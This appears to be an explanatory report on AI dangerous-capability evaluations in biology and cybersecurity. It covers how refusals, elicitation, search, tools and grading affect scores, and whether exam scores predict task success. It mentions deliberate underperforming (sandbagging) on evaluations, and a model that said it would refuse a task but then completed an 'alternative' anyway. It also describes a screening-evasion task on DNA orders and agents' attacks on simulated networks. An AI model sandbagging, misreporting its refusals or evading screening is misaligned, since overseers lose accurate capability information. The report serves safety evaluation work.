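OpenAI has released the same model with two different limits on what it will answer, so comparing the two versions can show how much refusals hide. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that GPT-Rosalind-6, a version for biology and drug development, has the same weights, or learned parameters, as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI added no training data and changed only what the model will answer and who may use it.

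The two versions took a test of biological-risk knowledge that OpenAI developed with Gryphon Scientific. Astra refused 29.2 per cent of the questions and scored 63.3 per cent, while GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4 per cent and scored 78.3 per cent. Since the weights are identical, the 15-point gap in scores almost certainly comes from the refusals rather than from a difference in knowledge.

OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, to estimate how much ability the safety training may be hiding. GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 85.0 per cent this way, above the 80 per cent that OpenAI treats as a sign of "High" capability, but just below 80 per cent when refusals were counted as wrong. If the model had answered every question, its score would have fallen somewhere in the range between these two figures. When the threshold is also in that range, the result depends on how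 refusals are counted, and the higher figure is the cautious choice in a hazard evaluation.

Evaluators can avoid the choice by testing a version that doesn't refuse. For GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio had both the expected launch version and a "railfree" one. A railfree model has neither the developer's filters nor the refusals a model normally learns in training. Outside evaluators depend on the developer for such a version.

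A model can also lose marks because of weak elicitation, meaning the evaluator's prompts, tools and settings don't bring out its best performance. *BenchBench-Protocol* shows how much this can affect scores. Each model attempted every task ten times, and an answer scored zero if the model refused or got the format wrong. The fourth column of the table recalculates the score without those answers, which assumes they would have been as good as the rest. The last column gives the expected score if someone always picked the best of the ten attempts.

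| Model | Average score | Refused or wrongly formatted | Score without those answers | Best of ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.2% | 0% | 59.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.1% | 0% | 47.1% | 57.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 45.7% | 4.2% | 47.7% | 62.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.3% | 0% | 41.3% | 52.7% |
| GLM 5.2 | 36.9% | 12.1% | 42.0% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 34.1% | 7.1% | 36.7% | 47.6% |

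GLM 5.2 never refused, but it got the format wrong on 181 of 1,490 attempts. Excluding those attempts would move it from eighth to fifth among the nine models. A user who received a garbled answer would ask again, so a zero for a formatting error is weak evidence of how useful the model could be.

The best-of-ten scores are an upper limit, because someone has to recognise the best answer, which a specialist might manage but a novice might not. With a majority vote, nobody has to recognise the right answer. For the scores of 63.3 and 78.3 per cent above, OpenAI took the most frequent of 32 answers to each question. A model that gives the right answer on 40 per cent of attempts and each of three wrong answers on 20 per cent is wrong more often than right, but the right answer will usually be the most frequent of 32.

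More computing time and better tools can also raise a score. OpenAI expected GPT-5.5 Pro to outperform the specialised GPT-Rosalind-5.5 in some areas of biology because it has roughly ten times the computing budget for each answer. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) write in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that software that lets a model plan, call other programs and act on their output can make the whole system more capable than the bare model. A test of the bare model may therefore underestimate what a user could do with it.

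The simplest of these tools is web search. A closed-book test, in which the model can't look anything up, may underestimate a model that most people use with search. A correction by OpenAI gives a rough idea of the effect. According to Infobae, the company lowered GPT-6 Astra's score on World Class Bio from 61.6 to 59.2 per cent, or by about two questions out of 96, because the model had used search in the first run and the models it was compared with had not. Search could add more on a test of published facts, because World Class Bio is so specialised that there may be little to find online.

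The corrected score is also well below the 68 per cent that SecureBio reported for the older GPT-5.6 Sol on the same test. When a newer model does worse than its predecessor, an evaluator should check whether refusals or settings lowered the score before concluding that the newer model knows less. A model might also underperform on purpose, and an evaluator could not tell this from a low score alone.

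Search can also make scores too high, because a model may find the answer key if the questions and key are public. Evaluators can leave search on with much less risk of this if they use unpublished material, such as TroubleshootingBench's procedures. In *BenchBench-Protocol*, every model could search, but the closed models used their own developers' search tools and the open models used a separate service. Some of the differences between models may therefore come from the search tools, and without a closed-book run nobody can tell how much search contributed.

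### What a careful tester reports

A single percentage can't separate these causes, so a careful tester reports several. Suppose a model scores 80 per cent on multiple-choice questions and 45 per cent on open-ended versions of the same questions. It refuses 10 per cent of the open-ended questions, and with search its open-ended score rises to 60 per cent. These results show that the model recognises many more correct answers than it produces, and that refusals account for at most 10 of the 35 points between the two formats. They also show that someone using the model with search would get better answers than the closed-book score suggests.

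Refusal rates are most useful when reported with two scores, one that counts refusals as wrong and one that counts them as right. If the model could use search during the test, the tester should also check whether it opened a page containing the test's questions or answers.

The margin of error should account for related questions. TroubleshootingBench has 156 questions but only 52 procedures, and a model that misunderstands one procedure may get all three of its questions wrong. Sivakumar and colleagues accounted for this by resampling whole protocols instead of single tasks. Their 95 per cent confidence interval for Claude Opus 5's score runs from 56.8 to 61.5 per cent.

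That interval leaves out the uncertainty in the marking. GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the nine models tested, marked all the answers. When Sivakumar and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 re-mark 20 of the tasks, scores rose by 5.7 points on average. They report no significant difference between the markers, but their interval for the rise, 3.8 to 7.8 points, excludes zero. The score for Claude Opus 5's own answers rose most, from 55.0 to 65.6 per cent. This may be a bias towards its own style, or better answers may contain more borderline points.

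Only two pairs of neighbouring models swapped places in the ranking. A fixed cutoff would be less reliable than the ranking. If the safety threshold were 60 per cent on those 20 tasks, Claude Opus 5 would be below it with one marker and above it with the other.

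## Do models that answer science questions well also complete scientific tasks on a computer?

AI models that do well on science exams often do well at scientific work on a computer too. This doesn't yet show that exam scores predict performance on that work, because few models have published scores on both and stronger models tend to be better at most things. The available comparisons are also mixed, with some question scores ranking models in much the same order as a harder test and others showing little agreement with it.

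### What a good comparison needs

The ideal study would give many models the same exam and the same tasks, under the same settings, and compare the two rankings. A common measure is Spearman's rank correlation. If *d* is the difference between a model's positions in the two rankings and *n* is the number of models, the correlation is

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

It is 1 if both rankings have the same order, −1 if one reverses the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

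A handful of models is too few to estimate the correlation precisely. If eight models gave a correlation of 0.7, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about zero to 0.94. If 40 models gave the same correlation, it would run from about 0.5 to 0.83.

The models should also be similar in general ability, so that the evaluator can test whether those that know more virology also do better at the laboratory tasks.

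### Laboratory work done in code

Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues tested eight models on *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of computer tasks that SecureBio developed. In Fragment Design, the agent has to divide a long DNA sequence into pieces that a supplier can make and a laboratory can join. In Liquid Handling Robot, it writes the program for a robot that joins such pieces. In Screening Evasion, it tries to get a sequence past the checks that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. Each task corresponds to a step on a possible route to a hazardous DNA sequence.

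The agents could write and run code, and for two of the tasks they could search the web. Each model attempted each task ten times. A program checked the finished design or script against several criteria and gave partial credit. The scores below leave out attempts the model refused.

| Model | Fragment Design | Screening Evasion | Liquid Handling Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 39% | 51% |
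| Claude Opus 4 | 71% (refused 52%) | Too few answers | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% (refused 50%) | Refused all | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% (refused 58%) | Refused all | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91% (refused 28%) | Refused all | 73% (refused 10%) |
| Qwen3.5 | 76% | 57% | 57% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 75% | 44% | 73% |
| Human experts, average | 33% | 22% | 20% |

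The models did worst on Screening Evasion. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the task having no published method, whereas the other two tasks draw on well-documented techniques. The experts' results fit that explanation, since the experts did about as badly on the robot task as on Screening Evasion. If the explanation is right, a knowledge test should predict success better on documented tasks than on ones that require a new idea. But the evidence is weak, because only one of the three tasks lacks a published method.

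The experts had doctorates in a relevant field or equivalent industry experience, and at least two years of programming in Python. They had up to five hours for each task and could not use AI. Between nine and 13 experts completed each task. All the models beat the median expert on every task for which they have a score, but on Fragment Design they may have needed only a score above zero to do so. The published average, standard error and percentiles for that task fit a pattern in which seven of the 12 experts scored zero, four scored about 75 per cent and one scored 100 per cent.

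The same pattern would explain why Qwen3.5, with a score of 76 per cent, is at the 92nd percentile of experts, while Kimi K2.5, with 75 per cent, is at the 58th. Qwen3.5 scored one point higher than the four experts who scored 75 per cent.

The experts also worked under different conditions from the models. Their instructions came from an earlier version of the test and contained more hints. They had to write code for jobs that biologists normally do with design software, and several lost marks through programming mistakes. Liu and colleagues think feedback after the first task would have raised the experts' scores. The baseline therefore measures how well biologists can program these tasks in an afternoon, which probably understates how well they could do the work with their usual tools.

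Model rankings differ between tasks, which is the more important result for predictive validity. Claude Sonnet 4 came second on Fragment Design and last on the robot task, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 came last on Fragment Design and tied for first on the robot task. Across all eight models, the rank correlation between the two tasks is about −0.35. Refusals distort this figure, but the correlation is still about −0.2 among the five models that refused fewer than half of the Fragment Design attempts.

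With so few models, neither figure differs reliably from zero. The robot scores are also imprecise, with standard errors of up to 14 points. But if the models' true rankings on the two tasks differ, no single exam score can rank them correctly on both. An evaluator would then have to specify which task the exam is supposed to predict.

### From the script to the test tube

A program that passes a simulation may still fail on a real robot, so Liu and colleagues tried the robot task in a laboratory. They used OpenAI's o4-mini-high, which had done well in the simulation. A person gave the model the supplier's instructions, photographs of the robot's work surface and information about the samples. The model worked out the quantities and wrote the program. When the robot's software rejected the program, the person passed the error message back, and the model usually corrected the mistake in one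 attempt. Once a program loaded, nobody changed it.

Sequencing confirmed that all three experiments joined the DNA correctly. Three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 29 per cent. The system also included a person, who handled the samples and relayed the errors.

The model did better in the laboratory than in the simulation. Liu and colleagues think this is because it sometimes submitted its work in the simulation without checking it thoroughly, while in the laboratory it had to keep revising until the program ran. A computer test can therefore underestimate what a model would achieve in a setting that reports its errors.

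TakeOverBench gives o4-mini a VCT score of 37 per cent, well above the virologists' average of 22. The model also completed a routine laboratory task. This shows that a model can both beat experts on an exam and complete such a task, but not that a model scoring 25 per cent would have failed the task.

OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports another result from physical lab work, in which changes proposed by GPT-5 made a standard procedure 79 times more efficient. This is an efficiency gain, not a success rate, so it can't be compared with an exam score to judge how well the exam predicts success.

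### Virology scores beside task scores

SecureBio gives the same models both its knowledge tests and its agentic tasks, so its reports are the closest thing to a direct comparison. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 got the highest VCT score SecureBio had measured, but it didn't beat the best earlier score on any ABC-Bench task. SecureBio judged the model's biological reasoning strong but noticed that it sometimes made simple tool-use mistakes that a virology exam cannot detect, such as submitting a program with faulty indentation.

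SecureBio's results rank three models on both tests. GPT-5.5 leads on VCT, and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks above GPT-5.4 because it also outscored every virologist and GPT-5.4 did not. On the robot task, Gemini has a perfect score, and GPT-5.5 did at least as well as GPT-5.4. If there are no ties, the rank correlation between the two tests is 0.5. Three models ranked at random would give a correlation of 0.5 or more half the time, so the result is almost worthless as evidence.

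Combining scores from different developers' reports would add models but create a new problem, because the reports may not use the same questions. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) points out that the reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 used an early variant of VCT with slightly different questions. A difference of a few points between two reports could therefore come from the questions rather than the models, and neighbours in a ranking are often only a few points apart.

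GPT-5.6 Sol scored high on both knowledge tests and computer-based tasks. It set records on three of SecureBio's four knowledge tests. It also matched or slightly exceeded every other model at rebuilding published biological AI tools from the papers that describe them, recovering 82 per cent of the original tools' performance on average. On ABLE, a set of nine protein-redesign tasks for AI agents, it had the best results on every task it did not refuse. SecureBio nevertheless concluded that the model still needed human input because its judgement was limited.

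Earlier agents had more trouble with ABLE. They could use protein-design tools, but SecureBio's *2025 in Review* describes them as "inconsistent at applying their knowledge" over the whole workflow. Some ABLE tasks only require the agent to name a suitable tool, so knowing which one to use is enough. In others, the agent must also run the tool and submit a design that other programs assess.

Refusals also differ between questions and tasks. A model that refuses an exam question usually gives no answer to mark. On ABLE, however, GPT-5.5 sometimes said it would not help and then went on to complete an "alternative" that met many of the original criteria. On one task it said this in every run and still scored points. On Screening Evasion, it partly or completely refused 23 per cent of attempts but typically submitted a partly correct answer. An evaluator who discards every run containing a refusal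 would therefore miss some of what the model did.

### The same subjects in more realistic settings

Another way to examine the link is to test the same subject under conditions more like real work. LABBench2 (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), the successor to LAB-Bench, covers most of the same research skills in more than 1,900 tasks. LAB-Bench often provided answer options and the relevant figure or DNA sequence. In LABBench2, the model usually has to write its own answer, and it may have to find the paper or open the file first.

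Every model scored lower on LABBench2 than on LAB-Bench in every family of tasks that the two benchmarks share. The drops ranged from 26 to 46 percentage points.

A fall this large makes the old score unreliable as a success rate. The old score could still rank models correctly if every model fell by the same amount, but the falls differed by as much as 20 points, which is enough to reorder models that started close together. Most of the questions are new, however, so harder questions may account for some of the fall and some of the variation.

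The tests on figures and tables offer a cleaner comparison. Laurent and colleagues tested models on 101 figures and 100 tables in three ways. They gave the model an image of the figure or table, the whole paper, or neither, in which case it had to find the paper itself. Scores fell at each step. Models read figures well when given the image, but much less well when they had to find the figure.

The molecular biology tasks had a similar problem. Models that could open the file did about as well with a DNA sequence in a file as with one in the prompt. They did very poorly when they had to retrieve the sequence themselves. A wrong record or a single wrong character can ruin a result even if the model understands the biology.

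When models could run code, their scores on the molecular biology tasks rose and moved closer together, and Laurent and colleagues called tools a "great equalizer". An exam taken without tools may therefore show large differences between models that would mostly disappear when the models are used with tools. Tools helped much less with specialised scientific databases, where finding the right record was still difficult.

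In 14 of LABBench2's tasks, the model has to design a complete DNA-cloning experiment, and software tests whether the plan would work. This is closer to completing a scientific task than answering a question correctly is, but it leaves out the lab work and the weeks of revision that real research takes.

### Hazards on a list and hazards in a room

*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gave 19 models multiple-choice questions about laboratory safety and open questions about 404 realistic laboratory scenarios. GPT-4o scored highest on the text-only multiple-choice questions, with 86.55 per cent. When models had to list the hazards in a scenario themselves, none exceeded 70 per cent.

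The models also ranked differently on the open test than on the exam. The smaller GPT-4o-mini had the highest score for identifying hazards, at 67.85 per cent, ahead of GPT-4o, which had done better on the exam. GPT-4o-mini led because it wrote longer lists, and a longer list has more chances to include what the marker wants. When Zhou and colleagues had every model list exactly three, five or ten hazards, GPT-4o moved back ahead, matching their order on the exam. A similar reversal among Mistral's models remained, so length doesn't explain every change of order.

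Open questions weren't always harder. DeepSeek-R1 scored 84.49 per cent on the multiple-choice questions and 85.85 per cent when it had to predict the consequences of an action in a scenario. Models had more difficulty noticing what could go wrong than explaining what would follow, a difference that a single comparison of multiple-choice and open scores would hide. These models are also older, and they only described laboratory work, so the results are weak evidence of whether a current agent would work safely.

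### One general ability behind many scores

Exam scores and task scores can rise together because both depend on general ability. A person who reads carefully, plans well and notices mistakes will probably do better than average on both a baking exam and a driving test, but the baking exam is still a poor way to decide who should get a driver's license. For AI models, this is called the common-factor problem. Training with more data and computing power tends to improve many abilities at once, so models' scores on unrelated subjects become correlated.

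*LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* covers models released between November 2022 and April 2025. Over that period, the best score on the text-only part of VCT rose more than fourfold, and several models reached or passed expert level on WMDP's biology questions, part of LAB-Bench and a general science exam. Any other ability that improved during that time, such as an agent's ability to run a laboratory robot, would correlate with all of these scores.

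One remedy is a partial correlation, which estimates how closely two scores agree once a third has been taken into account. If *x* is the knowledge score, *y* the task score and *z* a measure of general ability, the partial correlation is

(*r*<sub>xy</sub> − *r*<sub>xz</sub>*r*<sub>yz</sub>) / √((1 − *r*<sub>xz</sub>²)(1 − *r*<sub>yz</sub>²)),

where each *r* is the ordinary correlation between two of the scores. Suppose knowledge and task success correlate at 0.6, and each correlates with general ability at 0.8. The partial correlation is then about −0.11. The exam looked like a fair predictor, but all of its predictive value came from general ability.

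A large enough set of scores to try this on comes from chemistry. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BEAKER*, tested 28 models on 1,000 questions about photographs and videos of chemical laboratories. The questions fall into four groups:

- Knowledge: which piece of equipment is this, what state is the sample in, and does the setup follow safe practice?
- Experimentation: what operation is under way, and how do the steps and equipment fit together?
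- Reasoning: in what order did events happen, and what did the experiment show?
- Actionability: exactly where should a robot take hold of the equipment, and along what path should it move?

Actionability is the closest of the four to carrying out a task, because the model has to mark positions on the image that a machine could use. It still doesn't measure task success, because no machine acts on the answer. The models did by far the worst on it, averaging 9.7 out of 100 for marking where to act, while human chemists scored 88.

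The table gives rank correlations calculated from the 28 models' published scores. The last column uses the Reasoning score as a rough stand-in for general ability.

| Scores compared | Rank correlation | With Reasoning held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and Experimentation | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Knowledge and Actionability | 0.24 | −0.40 |
| Experimentation and Actionability | 0.28 | −0.40 |

Models rank in much the same order on Knowledge as on Experimentation, and general ability explains only part of that agreement. This is some of the best evidence that a score on factual questions can reflect more than general ability. But both groups contain only multiple-choice questions, so some of the remaining agreement may come from the format.

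For Actionability, the weak positive relation becomes negative. Among models with similar Reasoning scores, those that knew more about the laboratory were, if anything, worse at marking where to act. This is probably because several of the 28 models were built to guide robots, and their developers trained them to locate objects, not to recognise chemical apparatus. The 95 per cent interval for the estimate of −0.40 runs from about −0.68 to −0.02. That interval treats the models as independent, but several are variants of one another, so the uncertainty is probably greater. The safest reading is that the knowledge score didn't help to predict this ability.

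A model can score higher than another on Knowledge and much lower on Actionability. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have almost identical overall scores, 55.4 and 55.5. Gemini scored five points higher on Knowledge, but it scored only 17.2 on Actionability, compared with 40.0 for GPT-5.5.

A model can clearly improve in general ability without improving at every skill. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into one capability score, which is about 146 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 155 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored 13 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on BEAKER's Knowledge questions, but almost nine points lower on Actionability.

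Training can also change one ability while barely affecting another. RynnBrain-CoP-8B, a variant of the robot-control model RynnBrain-8B, scored 28.6 for marking where to act, compared with 3.2 for the original. Its Knowledge score was slightly lower, at 32.2 compared with 33.9. An evaluator who checked only the Knowledge score would have missed the improvement in marking where to act.

OpenAI made GPT-Rosalind-5.5 by further training GPT-5.5, and describes the two models as comparable outside biology, with GPT-Rosalind-5.5 stronger within it. A difference between their results on a laboratory task would therefore be more likely to reflect biological skill than a difference between two unrelated models. LabCritics' *LifeSciBench* reports that GPT-Rosalind passed 36.1 per cent of the tasks in OpenAI's LifeSciBench test and GPT-5.5 passed 25.7 per cent.

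The 10-point gain suggests that specialised training improves more than the recall of facts. But LifeSciBench marks responses against a list of criteria, and OpenAI built both the test and the models. A stronger check would give both models a knowledge test and a set of tasks like ABC-Bench's, with refusals switched off. If the specialised model scored higher on the knowledge test but not on the tasks, its extra knowledge would have made no difference to those tasks.

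### Whether procedural questions predict better than factual ones

Procedural questions look more like practical work than knowledge questions do, so many test designers expect them to be more informative. When FutureHouse released *LAB-Bench*, Rodriques (2024) contrasted it with science tests that measure knowledge and presented its questions as a measure of whether models can perform research tasks. Two years later, *LifeSciBench* (Liu, Ho and colleagues) still described the vast majority of biology benchmarks as narrow and purely knowledge-based. Neither claim shows which kind of question better predicts task success.

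There is good reason to expect a difference, because explaining a failure requires a model to connect several facts and rule out other causes, as people do in practical work. But neither kind of question requires the model to carry out the work, so neither would have revealed GPT-5.5's indentation errors or the trouble models had finding the right record in LABBench2.

BEAKER allows a rough comparison because its Knowledge questions are mostly factual and its Experimentation questions mostly procedural. Scores on both correlated weakly with Actionability, at 0.24 and 0.28 respectively. With Reasoning held constant, both correlations were about −0.40. Procedural questions therefore did not clearly predict Actionability better than factual ones, although the Actionability tasks involved marking an image rather than completing an experiment.

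Procedural tests do currently have a practical advantage because they are less saturated. The two Amazon models that scored almost the same on WMDP were 14 points apart on ProtocolQA, so only the procedural test showed a gap that might reflect a difference in performance. This advantage exists because the questions are hard, and it would disappear once models mastered them. A sufficiently hard factual test, such as World Class Bio, also separates models.

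A fair comparison of factual and procedural questions would match them for difficulty and subject. For a task such as programming a laboratory robot, specialists could write 100 questions of each kind about the same technique, and evaluators could give them to several dozen models that then attempt the task. The evaluators would predict each model's success from its general ability alone, then from general ability and the factual score, and then from general ability and the procedural score. If adding the procedural score reduced the errors for models that weren't used to fit the predictions, and adding the factual score didn't, evaluators would have a reason to prefer procedural questions.

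## Do security knowledge tests predict success in cyberattacks?

Security exams have so far poorly predicted how far a model gets in a simulated cyberattack, although published scores on both exist for only a handful of models. Cybersecurity allows a cleaner comparison than biology because the model can do the whole task itself, without a person to handle samples. An evaluator can place an agent in a closed network of practice computers, where it types commands, reads the output and tries again. Success is easy to check because the agent has to retrieve a piece of text planted on the target, called a flag. The evaluator can then reset the network and repeat the attempt.

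### The exams

WMDP's cybersecurity questions have the same four-option format as its biology questions. CyberMetric is another four-option test, with about 10,000 questions on subjects such as cryptography and network security. *RedSage* (2026), which presents a language model for security work, reports that CyberMetric's questions were produced from official standards, books and research papers using automated retrieval and text generation.

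CTIBench covers threat intelligence, the study of who attacks computer systems and how. One of its questions asks which strategy "aims to create an allowlist for valid input", meaning a list of the inputs a program will accept. Stanford AIMS Lab shows the answers of five older models, all of which wrongly chose "use canonicalized data". The other options were to assume all input is malicious, to test the decoding process and to perform regular audits. None of these describes an allowlist either, so the question seems to test recall of how some source text grouped its advice, and a programmer who writes allowlists every day could easily get it wrong.

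MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, wrote a more practical exam as part of OCCULT, its framework for testing models' offensive abilities. The multiple-choice questions are about scenarios in an attack. Cyber Security News' *MITRE Details New Framework OCCULT for Managing AI Security Threats* explains that details such as usernames and network addresses change at random, which makes memorised answers less useful.

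CTFKnow is the exam closest to the practical tests. Its designers wanted to measure technical knowledge separately from reasoning, so they based it on what people needed to know to solve real competition problems. They collected more than 10,000 solution write-ups from over 700 competitions (*Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, 2025).

### Flags and practice networks

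The simplest practical tests are capture-the-flag problems. Cybench, the set developers cite most often in the reports discussed here, has 40 professional-level problems from past competitions. Each is self-contained, so an agent that fails one can still solve the others.

Cybench scores depend heavily on how many attempts a model gets. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) counts a problem as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds, and by that measure four models solved between 7 and 11 of the 40 problems. Other evaluators count a single attempt. A model with a 20 per cent chance of solving a problem in one attempt would have an 89 per cent chance under Meta's rule.

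Models can also learn these problems in advance. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 81 papers on AI agents that break into systems to test their security, and found that developers now use capture-the-flag platforms for training as well as testing. A high score may therefore partly reflect practice on the format. CTFusion, a benchmark in the survey, detected 71 cases of memorisation, and success fell by 29 per cent after its makers removed them.

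Cyber ranges are larger than capture-the-flag problems. A range is a simulated network of several computers in which the agent has to complete a chain of steps, each depending on what it found or gained earlier. Capture-the-flag problems test whether an agent can do one difficult thing, while ranges also test whether it can keep track of a long operation.

### Models that took both

In the starkest comparison, He and colleagues found that GPT-4o answered 87.83 per cent of CTFKnow's multiple-choice questions correctly but completed only 19.5 per cent of actual capture-the-flag tasks. The questions came from write-ups of such tasks, so a difference in subject matter probably doesn't explain the gap. But one model's results can't show whether models that score higher on the questions also complete more tasks, and GPT-4o is an old model.

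In Amazon's comparison of Nova Premier with the older Nova Pro, Krishna and colleagues found that Nova Premier did clearly better on a collection of public security questions but showed no consistent improvement on 40 capture-the-flag problems. Its individual attempts help to explain why. Nova Premier solved an easy problem without help, but on several harder ones it identified the weakness and described a sound plan, then stopped before carrying out the calculation or writing the program.

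Safeguards may have caused some of those failures. A content filter blocked the model's output in one case, and Krishna and colleagues suspect that safety training made the model underperform in others. The flat score therefore doesn't prove that the model lacked the practical ability. The test was also too small to detect a modest gain, since a solve rate of 20 per cent on 40 problems has a standard error of about six percentage points.

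Amazon's next comparison found higher task success with little change in knowledge scores, whereas the earlier one had found higher knowledge scores without an improvement in task success. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) reports that the model scored above 85 per cent on CyberMetric and another knowledge test, level with or slightly above Amazon's earlier models. Its Cybench score was 7.5 per cent higher than Nova Pro's, a difference of three problems if that means percentage points.

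*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) combined four knowledge scores with Cybench, ten small cyber ranges and a contest in which two AI teams defend identical systems while attacking each other's. Four models have scores on both the knowledge tests and Cybench. Two of them, alias0 and alias1, belong to Alias Robotics, the company that led the study.

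| Model | SecEval | CyberMetric | Average of four knowledge scores | Cybench | Ranges | Contests won, drawn, lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| alias0 | 78% | 88% | 79% | 14% | 30% | – |
| alias1 | 72% | 89% | 77% | 31% | 50% | 25%, 45%, 30% |
| GPT-5 | 70% | 87% | 73% | 28% | 60% | 40%, 40%, 20% |
| Qwen3-32B | 71% | 88% | 72% | 10% | – | 0%, 0%, 100% |

SecEval has more than 2,000 multiple-choice questions on nine areas of security. The other two knowledge scores, included in the average, come from CTIBench.

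A model's rank on the knowledge tests doesn't predict its rank on Cybench or the ranges well. GPT-5 has the lowest score on both SecEval and CyberMetric, yet it came second on Cybench and first on the ranges. The company's alias0 has the highest average knowledge score but solved less than half as much of Cybench as alias1. The rank correlation between average knowledge score and Cybench score is 0.4, and a random ordering of four models would produce a correlation at least that high three times in eight. The three models with both knowledge and range scores rank on the ranges in the reverse of their knowledge order, which would happen by chance one time in six.

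Qwen3-32B is the clearest individual case. It scored a point higher than GPT-5 on CyberMetric and lost every contest.

The match is poor partly because the exams barely separate these models. Their CyberMetric scores differ by two points, while their Cybench scores differ by 21. CyberMetric's two-point difference is probably real, since the test had 4,500 questions, but it is far too small to explain why one model solves three times as many problems as another. If the sample had included much weaker models, the correlation would almost certainly have been higher, mostly because general ability raises both scores.

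Sanz-Gómez and colleagues put more weight on the gap between knowledge scores of 70 to 89 per cent and success rates of 20 to 50 per cent on practical tests than on the change in ranking. The gap is weaker evidence, because guessing raises the exam scores and the share of contests a model wins depends on its opponents. Their more useful finding is that combining a model with a suitable agent program improved its contest results by a factor of up to 2.6, which an exam given to the model alone can't measure.

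*OCCULT* (Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues, 2025) also has both kinds of test, but its most prominent results on each come from different models. DeepSeek-R1 correctly answered 91.8 per cent of the 183 questions in the longer version of MITRE's exam, and GPT-4o 85.2 per cent, according to Cyber Security News. On the practical tests, *OCCULT* highlights the Llama and Mixtral families, which did markedly better than earlier models as attackers in a simulated network.

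The simulation also measured how detectable each model's attack was, which exams leave out. A model may know that an attacker should avoid attention and still attract it. Llama 3.1-70B reached its objective in eight steps and left 32 traces that a defender could have found, while Command R+ took 34 steps and left 200. All the models set off several times as many alerts as human operators do.

### A 32-step attack

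The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, first asked chatbots questions, then used capture-the-flag problems, and later cyber ranges. Its range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, and AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The agent starts with access to the network.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all the steps, doing so in three of ten attempts and averaging 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished six of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished three of ten.

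Two equally capable models could complete three and six attempts out of ten by chance. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for their success rates overlap, running from about 7 to 65 per cent and from about 26 to 88 per cent. Results on a second cyber range, AISI's "Cooling Tower", make a real improvement more likely. The newer version finished it in three of ten attempts, and no model had finished it before.

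AISI published no exam scores with these results, so nobody can directly calculate how much the models' knowledge improved over the same months. Scores on a test like CyberMetric can't have risen much, because GPT-5 had already scored 87 per cent in 2025, leaving at most 13 points to gain. The two versions of Mythos Preview are stages of a single model, and a change large enough to double its completions might not have affected its exam scores.

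Practical scores have kept rising since. In September 2026, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38 per cent) of the 226 problems in FrontierCyber, which are based on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15 per cent). The security company Irregular carried out the evaluation with OpenAI and published the results.

### What step-by-step reliability implies

A 32-step attack magnifies small differences in reliability even more than a 20-step job does. If an agent succeeds at each step with probability *p*, the steps are independent and it gets one try at each, its chance of completing *n* steps is

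*p*<sup>*n*</sup>.

In a 32-step task, an agent that succeeds at 90 per cent of individual steps finishes about 3 per cent of attempts. At 95 per cent it finishes about 19 per cent, and at 98 per cent about 52 per cent. On this simple model, completions would double from three in ten to six in ten if the success rate per step rose by about two percentage points, from 96.3 to 98.4 per cent. That gain is no larger than the spread of CyberMetric scores among the *CAIBench* models.

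AISI's figures allow a rough check on the formula, because they include average progress as well as completions. If the attempt ends at the first failure, the expected number of completed steps is

*p*(1 − *p*<sup>*n*</sup>)/(1 − *p*).

Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps implies a reliability of about 95.3 per cent per step. At that rate it should have finished about 22 per cent of its attempts, but it finished none. Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps implies that it should have finished about 46 per cent, but it finished 30 per cent. With ten attempts each, chance could explain both shortfalls. But we would also expect them if some steps are much harder than others, so that agents move quickly through the easy steps and get stuck on the hard ones.

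The more serious problem is that the formula allows only one try per step. When a command fails, the agent usually sees an error and can try something else. If it notices every failure, loses nothing by failing and has the same chance *p* on each try, its chance of passing a step within *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The table shows how this changes the chance of finishing all 32 steps.

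| Success on a single try | One try per step | Up to two tries | Up to three tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.001% | 5% | 42% |
| 90% | 3% | 72% | 97% |
| 95% | 19% | 92% | 99.6% |
| 98% | 52% | 99% | over 99.9% |

An agent that gets 70 per cent of its tries right and corrects itself twice is therefore more likely to finish than one that gets 95 per cent right and never checks. A knowledge exam measures something close to the first column, the chance that the first answer is correct, and gives no credit for noticing a mistake.

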